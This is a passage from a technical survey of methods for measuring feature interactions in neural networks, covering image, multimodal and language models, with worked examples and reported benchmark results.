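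Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, dealt with the correlations by using principal components as the features. These are patterns spread over the whole image whose strengths are uncorrelated across the dataset. To measure a trained network, they put a layer in front of it that converts the components back into pixels. On the small photos of CIFAR-10, the mean dimension was 2.97 for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101. The two much deeper networks had more interaction, as they did in the grid test of masked squares.

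These figures describe interactions between principal components, so they aren't comparable with those for pixels. A change of features can create or remove an interaction. For example, the product x₁x₂ is a pure interaction if both features average zero, but with u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, it equals (u² − v²)/2, which is additive in u and v. Principal components can also depend on each other in ways that correlation doesn't measure. Hahn and colleagues recommended using their figures mainly to compare networks and track them through training.

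### Removing the interactions between image and text

With only two features, the closest additive function is easy to compute, and one can run it as a classifier in its own right. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, did this for networks that receive a picture and a piece of text. They treated the whole picture v as one feature and the whole text t as the other. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), runs the network on every combination of N texts and N pictures, including mismatched ones. The projected output for a pair is

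EMAP(t, v) = average output for t over all pictures + average output for v over all texts − overall average

Hessel and Lee proved that no additive function has a smaller squared error over the N² combinations than the projection. The projection removes only interactions between text and picture, so words can still interact with other words, and image patches with other patches.

The worked example has three texts and three pictures. Each cell gives the network's logit, followed by the projected logit in brackets. The matching pairs are on the diagonal.

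| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 (−0.80) | 0.3 (0.07) | −0.2 (−0.47) |
| Text 2 | 0.8 (1.23) | 3.0 (2.10) | 1.1 (1.57) |
| Text 3 | 1.1 (0.17) | −0.1 (1.03) | 0.7 (0.50) |

The first cell, for instance, is −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. Interactions make up 34% of the variance in this table, but all three true pairs keep the sign of their logit after the projection. A classifier that outputs yes for positive logits would therefore give the same outputs as before, so accuracy can stay the same even when the projection removes a sizeable interaction.

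Hessel and Lee first checked the method on synthetic data in which the label depended on whether two vectors, one for each input, pointed in similar directions. That rule requires multiplying the inputs. A neural network got 99.0% of the labels right before the projection and 53.8% after it. Guessing would get 50%.

They then tested LXMERT, a 2019 transformer that processes text and pictures together, on VQA2 and GQA, two sets of questions about photos. The questions in both sets were balanced so that neither the text nor the picture alone would be enough to answer them.

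| Questions | LXMERT | After projection | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA2 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The losses of 30 and 19 points show that LXMERT relied heavily on interactions between question and picture. The projection still did much better than always giving the most common answer, and about as well as older models given only the question. The answer can often be guessed from the question alone, as with "what colour is the banana?"

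### Seven tasks without such balancing

The results were very different on seven tasks based on social media posts, which nobody had designed to require interactions. For each task, Hessel and Lee trained several models that could combine text and picture, then projected the best one. The best was a version of LXMERT for three tasks and a polynomial support vector machine, a simpler model that can multiply features, for the other four. They also trained a linear model, which is already additive.

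| Task | Measure | Best interactive model | After projection | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of an Instagram post | AUC | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| How its text and picture combine in meaning | AUC | 74.4 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
| How closely its text and picture overlap | AUC | 81.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Relation of text to picture in a tweet | F1 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| More popular of two Reddit posts | Accuracy | 64.2 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
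| Sentiment of a tweet, first dataset | AUC | 75.5 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| Sentiment of a tweet, second dataset | Accuracy | 80.9 | 80.7 | 76.1 |

On six of the seven tasks, removing the interactions changed the score by at most 0.4 points. On those six, the model and its projection also chose the same label for more than 95% of posts, so the similar scores did not come from different mistakes that cancelled out. Retraining with a different random start gave about the same level of agreement.

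The exception was deciding whether a tweet's picture adds meaning and whether it shows what the text describes. On this task, the projection changed 14.5% of the labels and lowered F1 (a score that combines the precision of the labels with the share of true cases found) by 2.4 points. One tweet it got wrong was about a dog with eyebrows that might be hard to notice in the photo without the caption.

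The last row of the table shows why Hessel and Lee distrusted the usual way of looking for interactions, which is to compare a flexible model with a linear one. The flexible model won by almost 5 points, and the projection kept nearly all of that gain. Nearly all of it must therefore have come from something other than interactions between text and picture, perhaps from interactions within the text or within the picture. Many researchers would have credited the gain to interactions between the two.

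In some of these tasks, the picture helped little in any form. A text-only model scored 89.9 on the purpose of Instagram posts and 81.2 on their overlap, both within 1.5 points of the best model. The text models also did much better than the picture models on all three Instagram tasks.

### Why the tasks may still need interactions

Hessel and Lee warned against concluding that the tasks themselves are additive. The projection describes one trained model on one dataset, and a better model might use interactions that this one doesn't.

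Hessel and Lee also argued that additive functions are too limited for most reasoning. With one yes-or-no feature in the text and one in the picture, there are 16 possible logical rules. A sum with a cut-off can reproduce all of them except XOR and its opposite. It can reproduce AND, for example, because the sum of two features exceeds 1.5 only when both are on. With three features in the text and three in the picture, they sampled more than five million random logical circuits and found none that an additive model could fit perfectly.

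They proposed three explanations for the strong additive results. First, the tasks may not require complex reasoning across text and picture. They thought this could not be the full explanation wherever people outperform the models. Second, the models may be missing interactions, which might account for that difference. Third, even an additive model that matches people on a fixed dataset can fail once someone adds well-chosen examples.

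Models may also need a lot of data to learn interactions. The seven datasets ranged from about 600 to 87,000 pairs, and five had 4,000 or fewer. Finally, the models may have represented each input too poorly to learn how the two combine. For example, a network that can't recognise a sarcastic caption can't learn how sarcasm changes the meaning of a photo.

Given the last two explanations, the finding that six of seven tasks hardly need interactions may not hold for current vision-language models, which train on far more data and mix words and image patches through many layers. LXMERT, by contrast, received each picture as 36 boxes around detected objects, and the other models used fixed summaries of the text and picture.

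### Newer vision-language models

No one seems to have published a repeat of these seven tests on models from 2025 and 2026, although repeating them would need only moderate compute. When the full set needed too much compute, Hessel and Lee used samples of 500 pairs, and each sample takes 250,000 runs.

The closest recent work concerns encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP-2, which score how well a caption matches a picture. They turn the caption and the picture each into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is a sum of products. The score must include interactions between caption and picture, because if it were a sum of one term for each, the same caption would rank first for every picture.

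Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, explained image-text similarity scores with one term for each image patch and text token and one for each pair. A version of CLIP with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, so they computed interactions only among the most important patches and tokens. On photos from the MS COCO and ImageNet datasets, explanations that included pairs outperformed those that scored each patch and token only individually.

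The result of a projection also depends on which input holds the information. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) describes adding machine-written captions to a dataset of hateful memes. By its estimates, the information shared by the text and picture rose by 109% on new examples, and the information found only in the picture fell by 27%. These figures describe the data, not a network's output. But if a caption mentions what the picture shows, an interaction between text and picture can become an interaction between two parts of the text. EMAP would keep that interaction, so the model would look more additive.

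### How the choice of inputs changes the share

The additive share depends on the distribution of inputs. The next table gives the shares for AND and XOR under four distributions. The second difference is 1 for AND and −2 for XOR in every row.

| How often the features are on | AND, additive share | XOR, additive share |
|---|---|---|
| Each half the time, independently | 67% | 0% |
| Each 90% of the time, independently | 95% | 78% |
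| Each 10% of the time, independently | 18% | 78% |
| Each half the time, in the same state 90% of the time | 91% | 0% |

If an output is the AND of two features, each independently on with probability p, additive effects explain a share 2p/(1 + p) of its variance. This share is high when both features are usually on, because most of the variation then comes from losing just one of them, and an additive function can reproduce that well. The additive function goes wrong mainly when both features are off, which happens in only 1% of cases when p = 0.9.

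In masking experiments, p is the fraction of the input that stays visible. Baniecki and colleagues made p an explicit setting by weighting each mask by its probability when each patch and word stays visible with probability p. They preferred values above one half because heavily masked pictures become unrecognisable. The choice of p affects both the fit and the scores. With interactions limited to pairs, a feature's score is its own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions. The wheel in the synergy network would score 1 + 2p, which is 2 when p is one half and 2.8 when p is 0.9.

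Fel and colleagues found that masking fewer words gave a better ranking of the words in film reviews. They ranked words with a signed version of the total index, then deleted the top-ranked words and tracked a BERT model's prediction. Masks that removed half the words often removed the most important ones, and the deletion score improved from 0.598 to 0.527 (lower is better) when the masks kept 95% of the words instead. Occlusion scored 0.531.

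In the digit network, the choice of pixel distribution affected the mean dimension far more after the softmax than before it. The mean dimension of the probability of a 0 was 3.52 when the pixels came from images of 0s and 36.12 when they came from images of 1s. For the logit, the mean dimensions were 1.92 and 1.48.

In the last row of the table, the features are correlated. If two features nearly always agree, either one predicts AND quite well, and the cases that would reveal the interaction are rare. Photos and captions are correlated in the same way, because people write captions to fit the photos. Hessel and Lee avoided this problem by pairing every text with every picture, as earlier statisticians had advised. As a result, in a sample of 500 pairs, 99.8% of the combinations are mismatched, such as a question about a cat with a photo of a kitchen. The projection is fitted to the network's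 output on all the combinations, but the accuracy figures come only from the true pairs.

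## Second derivatives as evidence of interacting pixels

Masking experiments make large changes to a photo, such as replacing a whole patch with grey, whereas derivatives describe the effect of very small changes. The gradient method uses the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel. The mixed second derivative for pixels i and j is the rate at which the slope for pixel i changes as pixel j gets brighter. If this derivative isn't zero, nudging one pixel changes the effect of the other.

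*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* uses f = 3xy as its standard example. The slope for x is 3y, which is 3 when y is 1 and 3.3 when y is 1.1. The slope rises by 3 per unit of y, so the mixed derivative, ∂²f/∂x∂y, is 3. The same number comes from the second difference. If x rises by h and y by k,

f(x + h, y + k) − f(x + h, y) − f(x, y + k) + f(x, y) = 3hk

and dividing by hk gives 3. In most functions the mixed derivative varies from place to place. The second difference for a large change then equals the mixed derivative added up over the whole rectangle between the old and new values of x and y. A mixed derivative of zero at one input therefore doesn't rule out an interaction over a larger change.

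The sign of the second difference also depends on the signs of h and k. For 3xy, the second difference is negative if h is negative and k is positive, even though the mixed derivative is still 3. So telling synergy from redundancy also requires knowing whether each real pixel is brighter or darker than its baseline.

The table of all second derivatives is called the Hessian. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its Hessian has more than 22 billion entries. Researchers rarely compute all of them, but a single row, which holds one pixel's interactions with all the others, takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

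For models with fewer features, *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) computes the full Hessian on a sample of the data. To get a feature's interaction score, it takes the average absolute value of the feature's mixed derivative with each other feature, then adds up these averages.

### Why the derivative vanishes in ReLU networks

That score would be zero for every pixel if it were applied to the logits of a typical image classifier. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so its second derivatives are zero. The interactions arise where units switch, but those points take up so little of the input space that a photo almost never lies exactly on one.

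The unit max(0, wheel + frame − 1) from the bicycle example shows that the mixed derivative can be 0 even when two features interact. Suppose wheel and frame can take any value from 0 to 1 as the parts fade into view. The unit's slope with respect to wheel is 0 when the two values sum to less than 1 and 1 when they sum to more. With both parts fully visible, a small change to the frame leaves this slope at 1, so the mixed derivative is 0. It is also 0 with both parts masked, even though the second difference between the blank and the full picture is 1.

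One remedy is to smooth ReLU's corner. Janizek and colleagues did this after training by replacing ReLU with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(bz))/b, where z is the unit's input and a larger b gives a sharper bend. They cited a proof that the swap barely changes a network's outputs and gradient-based scores. For the bicycle unit, the results depend heavily on b.

| Sharpness b | Mixed derivative, both parts visible | Mixed derivative at the bend | Second difference |
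|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 0.99 |
| ReLU | 0 | undefined | 1 |

A gentle bend makes the interaction detectable from the derivative at the photo, but it turns the unit into a different function with a much weaker interaction. If the bend is sharp enough to preserve the function, the derivative at the photo is again almost zero. The other remedy is to add up the mixed derivative along a path from the baseline to the photo that crosses the bend. This works best together with smoothing.

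### Curvature from the softmax and the loss

A ReLU network's loss, unlike its logits, does have nonzero second derivatives. The usual loss is −log q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, asked whether heatmaps based on the gradient of the loss lose anything by leaving out its second derivatives.

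Their heatmaps show the change to the image, Δ, that raises the loss most for its size. If g is the gradient and H the Hessian of the loss, the second-order version maximises

g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ − λ‖Δ‖²

where the last term penalises large changes. The first-order version leaves out the term with H, and its solution is the gradient times a constant. Because the logits are linear around the image, Singla and colleagues could write the Hessian exactly:

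H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

Here p is the vector of class probabilities, diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities, and each column of W is the gradient of one logit.

For the proof, they assumed that the network is nearly certain of the correct class and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. With c classes, the middle matrix then consists of one dominant pattern and a remainder, with sizes in the ratio c to √(c − 2). The ratio is about 32 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet but only 3.5 for ten classes. Without the remainder,

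H ≈ ggᵀ / (1 − q)

Adding this Hessian makes the best Δ longer but leaves its direction the same, so the two heatmaps look identical after rescaling.

Singla and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random ImageNet photos with a ResNet-50. The two heatmaps were nearly the same when the network was confident and differed considerably when it was not. An SE-ResNet-50, which also contains smooth sigmoid units, showed the same trend. They did not resolve what happens with few classes. For exactly two, their formula makes H a multiple of ggᵀ at any confidence level.

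None of this shows that pixels don't interact. All the curvature in the formula comes from the softmax and the loss, because the logits have none near the image. The Hessian's entry for pixels i and j is about gᵢgⱼ/(1 − q), so any two pixels that affect the loss also interact in it, but these interactions leave the heatmap's pattern unchanged. The proof also works for any weights W, trained or not, and the team's simulation of it used a linear model with random weights. That model's logits are additive, so the result would look the same whether or not a network's logits contain interactions. The formula also doesn't cover masking a patch, which switches many units on and off.

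Singla and colleagues also tried to account for dependencies between pixels by adding a penalty that limits Δ to a few pixels. They called the resulting methods CAFO and CASO, for context-aware first-order and second-order. In CAFO, one can solve for each pixel separately, and the penalty only removes pixels with small gradients, so the heatmaps look cleaner but don't measure interactions.

### Integrated Hessians

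A score from integrated gradients is itself a function of the image, so the method can also explain its own scores. Janizek and colleagues applied it twice, once to get pixel i's score and again to find how much pixel j contributes to that score. The result, Integrated Hessians, is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

where x is the input and x′ the baseline. The entry for a pixel with itself has an extra term with the first derivative.

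The entries in row i sum to pixel i's integrated gradients score, and the whole table sums to the output minus the baseline output. If the network is additive, every entry for two different pixels is zero. Two networks that compute the same function have the same table, but Neural Interaction Detection can score them differently because it uses the first-layer weights.

Integrating second derivatives along a path from the baseline can reveal interactions that the ordinary Hessian misses, as in a network that Janizek and colleagues trained to compute XOR. When both features are on, the output equals its baseline value, so integrated gradients scores both features 0, the same as when both are off. The ordinary Hessian is also zero, because the output is flat around all four inputs. Integrated Hessians gives each feature 5.48 by itself and −5.48 for its interaction with the other.

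The values Integrated Hessians produces are not second differences. For 3xy, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), all four entries are 0.75. The pair gets 1.5 in total, and x and y each get 0.75 as individual effects, although neither changes the output alone. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) identifies this as a flaw and proposes a corrected version that assigns single-feature and pair effects directly and uses Integrated Hessians only to divide up terms with three or more features.

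The measured strength of an interaction also depends on how interaction is defined. For one trained network, *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (2020) reports an interaction strength of 0.81 × 10⁻⁴ using Integrated Hessians and 5.76 × 10⁻⁴ using a measure based on Shapley values.

A straight path can also miss an interaction entirely, because all the pixels fade in together. For example, the unit max(0, wheel − frame − 0.5) responds to a wheel without a frame. A masking experiment would detect this interaction, because the output is 0.5 with only the wheel visible and 0 under the other three masks, which gives a second difference of −0.5. Integrated Hessians would give 0, or nearly 0 with SoftPlus, because wheel and frame are always equal along the straight path and the unit never switches on.

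### Tests on made-up and real data

Janizek and colleagues compared detectors on generated data with ten features and a label that was the sum of 20 pair interactions. They fitted a three-layer network to the data. They then took the interaction terms that a detector ranked highest, multiplied them by random noise, retrained the network, and recorded how fast the error grew. They repeated this for five kinds of interaction, including products and maxima.

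Integrated Hessians found the strong interactions faster than the ordinary Hessian, Neural Interaction Detection and Archipelago's detector, and did about as well as two methods based on Shapley values. It was also much quicker than the Shapley methods, which would have needed an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 features. Averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data worked better than using any single baseline tested.

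On real data, the interactions were often easy to interpret. In a DistilBERT model, the negative adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" interacted positively with one another. The rating was already close to its minimum, so each further adjective lowered it less. In a model of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, Venetoclax had a strong negative interaction with Artemisinin, which matched separate laboratory data.

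Janizek and colleagues did not test photographs. They noted that single pixels carry little meaning and suggested that image models may need a method that handles interactions among larger groups of pixels.

In October 2025, *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* extended integrated gradients to groups of features. It treats integrated gradients as an operator, Aᵢ, which turns a function into another function that gives feature i's score. Applying two operators gives Integrated Hessians, which score pairs of features, and applying three, AᵢAⱼAₖ, gives a score for a triple. Summing a group's scores over one of its features gives the scores for groups with one fewer feature.

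The test function was 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈. A model fitted to 500 noisy samples recovered the expected pattern of interactions. However, the problem with 3xy gets worse at higher orders. If all the features go from 0 to 1, the operators assign only 22% (6/27) of the term 3x₁x₂x₃ to the triple, with 67% going to pairs and 11% to single features. The only real data were 416 house sales in Taipei, with six features each. A photo with 150,528 input values has more than 500 trillion triples, so an image version would need a way to choose among them.

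### Interactions between image regions

In *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (2021), Lerman, Venuto and colleagues used mixed derivatives to study how networks relate one part of an image to another. They first tested the derivatives on the ten functions from the Neural Interaction Detection paper. They trained networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and averaged the squared mixed derivatives at only four representative inputs. The average AUC was 0.975, compared with 0.92 for inferring interactions from the weights.

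For images, Lerman and colleagues worked with internal features instead of pixels. A convolutional network turns each region of an image into a list of numbers, and an existing method called Grad-CAM scores a region by combining those numbers with their gradients. Their method, Taylor-CAM, measures how much one region's score changes as another region's numbers change. In their example, a self-driving car should stop at a yield sign only if another car is coming, so changing the other car should change the sign's importance.

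A toy version used rectangles for cars and a red triangle for the yield sign. Taylor-CAM often paired the triangle with a rectangle, as expected, but in some pictures it paired one rectangle with the other rectangles. The network had learned a shortcut based on the fact that no two objects in a picture had the same colour. If there was a rectangle but no red rectangle, the network could identify the red object as the triangle.

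The main test used pictures of six coloured shapes and a network trained to answer questions about them. For each question, the team took 20 pictures for which the network answered correctly and checked whether a method's top pair of regions contained the object in the question and the object that determined the answer. The methods tested included GLIDER, an earlier method that also uses mixed derivatives, and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM scores regions one at a time, so the team used its two highest-scoring regions.

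| Question | Taylor-CAM | GLIDER | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which shape is closest to this object? | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| Which shape is furthest from it? | 55% | 35% | 50% |
| How many objects have its shape? | 60% | 45% | 40% |

On the second question, Taylor-CAM beat Grad-CAM by just one picture. In a study with ten people, participants who saw only the highlighted regions guessed the type of question correctly more often with Taylor-CAM than with Grad-CAM. For "closest" questions, they were right 76% of the time with Taylor-CAM and 44% with Grad-CAM.

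These results show that mixed derivatives can locate an interaction when the task requires one. They are weaker evidence about ordinary photo classifiers, since this network was of a type designed to relate pairs of regions. On real photos, where the task was to detect a person and a car together, the network overfitted and the team gave only example pictures. The team also relied on the softmax to make classifiers differentiable. If the rest of a classifier uses ReLU, all its mixed derivatives come from the softmax, as in Singla and colleagues' formula, and not from the way the network combines the two regions.

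### Growing sets of pixels

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, returned to individual pixels. Their method finds five sets of pixels in a photo and gives each set one score. To build a set, it

1. divides the photo into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts
2. picks as a seed the pixel with the highest integrated gradients score that lies in a segment not yet used
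3. computes the seed's row of the Hessian for the class logit and adds pixels whose entries exceed a threshold, normally 0.5
4. repeats step 3 from the pixels just added, until the set reaches 2,000 or 3,000 pixels or no more qualify.

Mehrotra and colleagues smoothed the ReLUs with a different curve because SoftPlus gave noisy patterns, which further suggests that the measured interactions depend on the smoothing.

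They justify growing sets from pairs by noting that every pair inside a larger interaction must interact, but the converse is not true. In x₁x₂ + x₁x₃, a set grown from feature 1 would include all three features, although 2 and 3 don't interact and the three have no joint interaction. The threshold also excludes large negative entries, which indicate interactions too. The pixels in a set of 2,000 are therefore linked by strong positive mixed derivatives, but they don't necessarily all interact jointly.

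The scoring step doesn't test for interaction either. For each sampled subset of the set, it adds up the absolute slope of the logit in that subset's direction along the path from the baseline, then sums the results across subsets. Mehrotra and colleagues describe this as an estimate of a Harsanyi dividend, but their sum lacks the alternating signs that cancel separate effects, so pixels that contribute additively would also get a positive score.

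The heatmaps were tested on ImageNet and on CUB, a dataset of bird species, with 1,000 correctly classified photos for each comparison. The test, called ROAD, removes the highest-scoring pixels first, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, and measures how far the network's performance falls. A higher number means a larger fall. The MoXI method builds up a group of image patches one at a time, and DeepLIFT gives each pixel a single score.

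| Dataset and network | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
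| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

On one measure of faithfulness, H-Sets beat the other interaction methods in every test, though sometimes by only 0.01 or 0.02. DeepLIFT, which ignores interactions, did better than H-Sets on two of the ImageNet networks. On a second measure, H-Sets did worse than Archipelago on DenseNet with both datasets, and most methods scored close to zero. H-Sets is also slow, taking 16 to 46 seconds per photo compared with less than 0.3 seconds for integrated gradients, and it has not been adapted to vision transformers.

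The comparison also included CAFO and CASO, whose ROAD scores agreed to two decimal places in all eight rows. This fits Singla and colleagues' finding that the Hessian of the loss adds little when the prediction is confident.

### How much the segments matter

Mehrotra and colleagues write that SAM's segments also limit which pixels can join a set, but the algorithm they print uses the segments only to choose the five starting points. This spreads the starting points over different parts of the picture, and a set can then grow across a segment's border.

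They ran versions with other segments and other seeds. The table gives the ROAD score averaged over the four networks.

| Seeds | Segments | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest integrated gradients score | SAM | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Highest integrated gradients score | Quickshift, a simpler method | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Highest integrated gradients score | None | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Random | SAM | 0.27 | 0.52 |
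| Random | None | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The segments helped a little when the seeds were well chosen and made almost no difference when they were random. In a separate check, the team trained a digit classifier on images with a meaningless patch that revealed the correct label. H-Sets highlighted the patch, so the segments did not force the explanation onto the digit.

The seeds mattered more than the segments, and they come from integrated gradients, which scores pixels one at a time. Raising the threshold for the Hessian entries from 0.1 to 0.8 on ImageNet with MobileNet barely changed the score, which stayed between 0.37 and 0.41, perhaps because enough pixels passed every threshold to fill the sets. Some of H-Sets' advantage may therefore come from marking a compact area around an important pixel. Growing sets from the same seeds by adding the nearest pixels, without second derivatives, would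 show how much the Hessian contributes.

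## Interactions among words and internal features in language models

A word, unlike a single pixel, has a meaning, so readers can often judge whether two words should affect each other. The features tested for additivity in a language model can be units inside the network as well as words in its input.

### Removing the least important word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words one at a time from the inputs of three networks. They gave each word a leave-one-out score, which is how much the network's confidence drops without that word. They then removed the lowest-scoring word, rescored the rest, and repeated this as long as the network's answer stayed the same. In an additive network, removing one word would not change the scores of the others.

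One network answered questions about a paragraph, such as "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" When "contest" was removed, "advertisement" had the highest score of the remaining words, but its score fell to the lowest when "QuickBooks" was removed too. This change in score is the second difference for "advertisement" and "QuickBooks", with the rest of the shortened question visible.

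These scores are differences in probability, so some of the change could come from the output scale. But if there were only two possible answers, additive logits would keep the words in the same order, because a higher logit always gives a higher probability. A question about a paragraph has many answers, so this argument is weaker here, but a word's fall from first place to last is hard to explain by the scale alone. The ranking does not show how large the interaction was.

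The team tried removing words in several orders and cut questions about paragraphs and questions about photos to an average of 2.3 words each without changing the networks' answers. People answered 41% of the shortened photo questions correctly, compared with 76% of the full ones. As with the small sets of pixels that are enough for an image classifier to recognize an image, this result doesn't prove that the other words were redundant.

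Some of the effect comes from how networks handle fragments that no one would write. When Feng and colleagues trained the paragraph network to be unsure about such fragments, they could only shorten its questions to an average of 5.0 words, and its accuracy on full questions barely changed.

### Grammar and idioms

Another way to study words is to ask whether interactions follow the structure of a sentence. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions in GPT-2, which predicts each word from the words before it, and BERT, which fills in a missing word from the words on both sides. For two tokens A and B (words or pieces of words), their measure is

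‖ v(all) − v(all but A) − v(all but B) + v(all but A and B) ‖ / ‖ v(all) ‖

where v is the list of probabilities for every possible predicted token and ‖ ‖ is the length of such a list. This is a second difference with all the other words visible, unlike the Shapley interaction index, which averages over many contexts. Taking the length discards the sign, so the measure cannot tell synergy from redundancy.

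In sentences from Wikipedia, tokens interacted less the further apart they were and the further they were from the predicted word. Distance has a similar effect in images. Singhvi and colleagues counted the grammatical links between two words, such as the single link between an adjective and its noun. Among pairs at the same distance in the sentence, those with fewer links tended to interact more. This pattern was stronger in BERT than in GPT-2, especially for words far apart.

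Words in idioms such as "break a leg" also interacted more strongly than other word pairs, as one would expect if the model does not build an idiom's meaning from its separate words. This held at all distances in BERT but only at longer ones in GPT-2. In a multilingual model, pieces of a single word interacted less than other neighbouring tokens. The team's explanation is that the missing piece can usually be predicted from the rest of the word, so masking it removes little information.

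### Searching among hundreds of words

These experiments tested only pairs. A 500-word film review contains about 255 billion sets of five words, so testing every set is impossible. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed a search method for inputs with up to about 1,000 features. It writes the masked output as a sum of terms, one for each set of features, whose signs depend on the mask. A term is positive if the mask hides an even number of the set's features and negative if it hides an odd number. For the bicycle network with synergy, which outputs 0, 1, 2 and 5, the sum is

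v = 2 ± 1 ± 1.5 ± 0.5

The first sign is plus if the wheel is visible, the second is plus if the frame is visible, and the third is plus if both or neither are visible. For example, with only the wheel visible, v = 2 + 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. An additive network has no terms for sets of two or more features. If all masks are equally likely, the square of each term is its contribution to the variance, so this is the earlier variance decomposition in another form.

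SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Each large term then leaves a distinctive pattern of signs across the outputs, which SPEX uses to identify the features in that term. With 100 features, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by exploiting the fact that large interactions usually contain smaller ones. On film reviews and captioned photos, when a set of features was among the largest terms, more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one of its features were too. ProxySPEX fits a series of small decision trees, which learn such nested patterns well, and extracts the terms from the trees. It does worse when a large interaction contains no important smaller ones.

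### Predicting unseen removals

Both teams compared their methods with additive models by measuring the share of the output's variance that each predicted on random masks not used for fitting. The tasks included rating film reviews, answering questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and answering questions that require counting or arithmetic.

On long inputs, SPEX predicted the outputs up to 20% better than additive methods. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better on average than LASSO, an additive linear regression that sets unhelpful weights to zero. If these are relative gains, LASSO explained about 80% to 87% as much of the variance as ProxySPEX did. As the number of masks grew, LASSO's predictions stopped improving while ProxySPEX's kept getting better, so more masks would not have closed the gap.

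Interaction models can also be less accurate than additive ones when there is too little data. SPEX only became competitive with LASSO at the larger numbers of masks, and SHAP scores did much worse than both. Butler and colleagues note that predicting the outputs from SHAP scores could be worse than always guessing the average output. All these comparisons used masks that hide half of the features on average, so some of the interactions may come from the model's response to text with so much missing.

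The interactions often made sense. In "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX detected an interaction between them. For one question with 128 sentences of background text, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

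An additive model may be good enough when only a few parts of the input matter. *ContextCite* (2024) presents a method for finding which sentences in a supplied text led a language model to write a particular statement. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes this method as much like LIME, with sentences as the features and LASSO for the linear fit.

The linear model predicts log-odds instead of probabilities. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which uses the same procedure, calls log-odds the more natural target for a linear model. It adds that language models often rely on only a few sources, so LASSO can fit the linear model with fewer masks than there are sources.

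ContextCite tested this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from a set of news articles and 1,000 from a set of questions, and found that a small number of masks was enough to fit a faithful linear model. The paper reports the linear model's average error in log-odds, which doesn't show what share of the variation the model explained, so the result can't be compared directly with those for SPEX. The tasks may also account for some of the difference, since a sentence in a news summary may depend on one sentence of the article, whereas the Wikipedia questions were designed to need several.

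### Additivity of sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a language model's activations, the numbers inside one of its layers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is an internal feature, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

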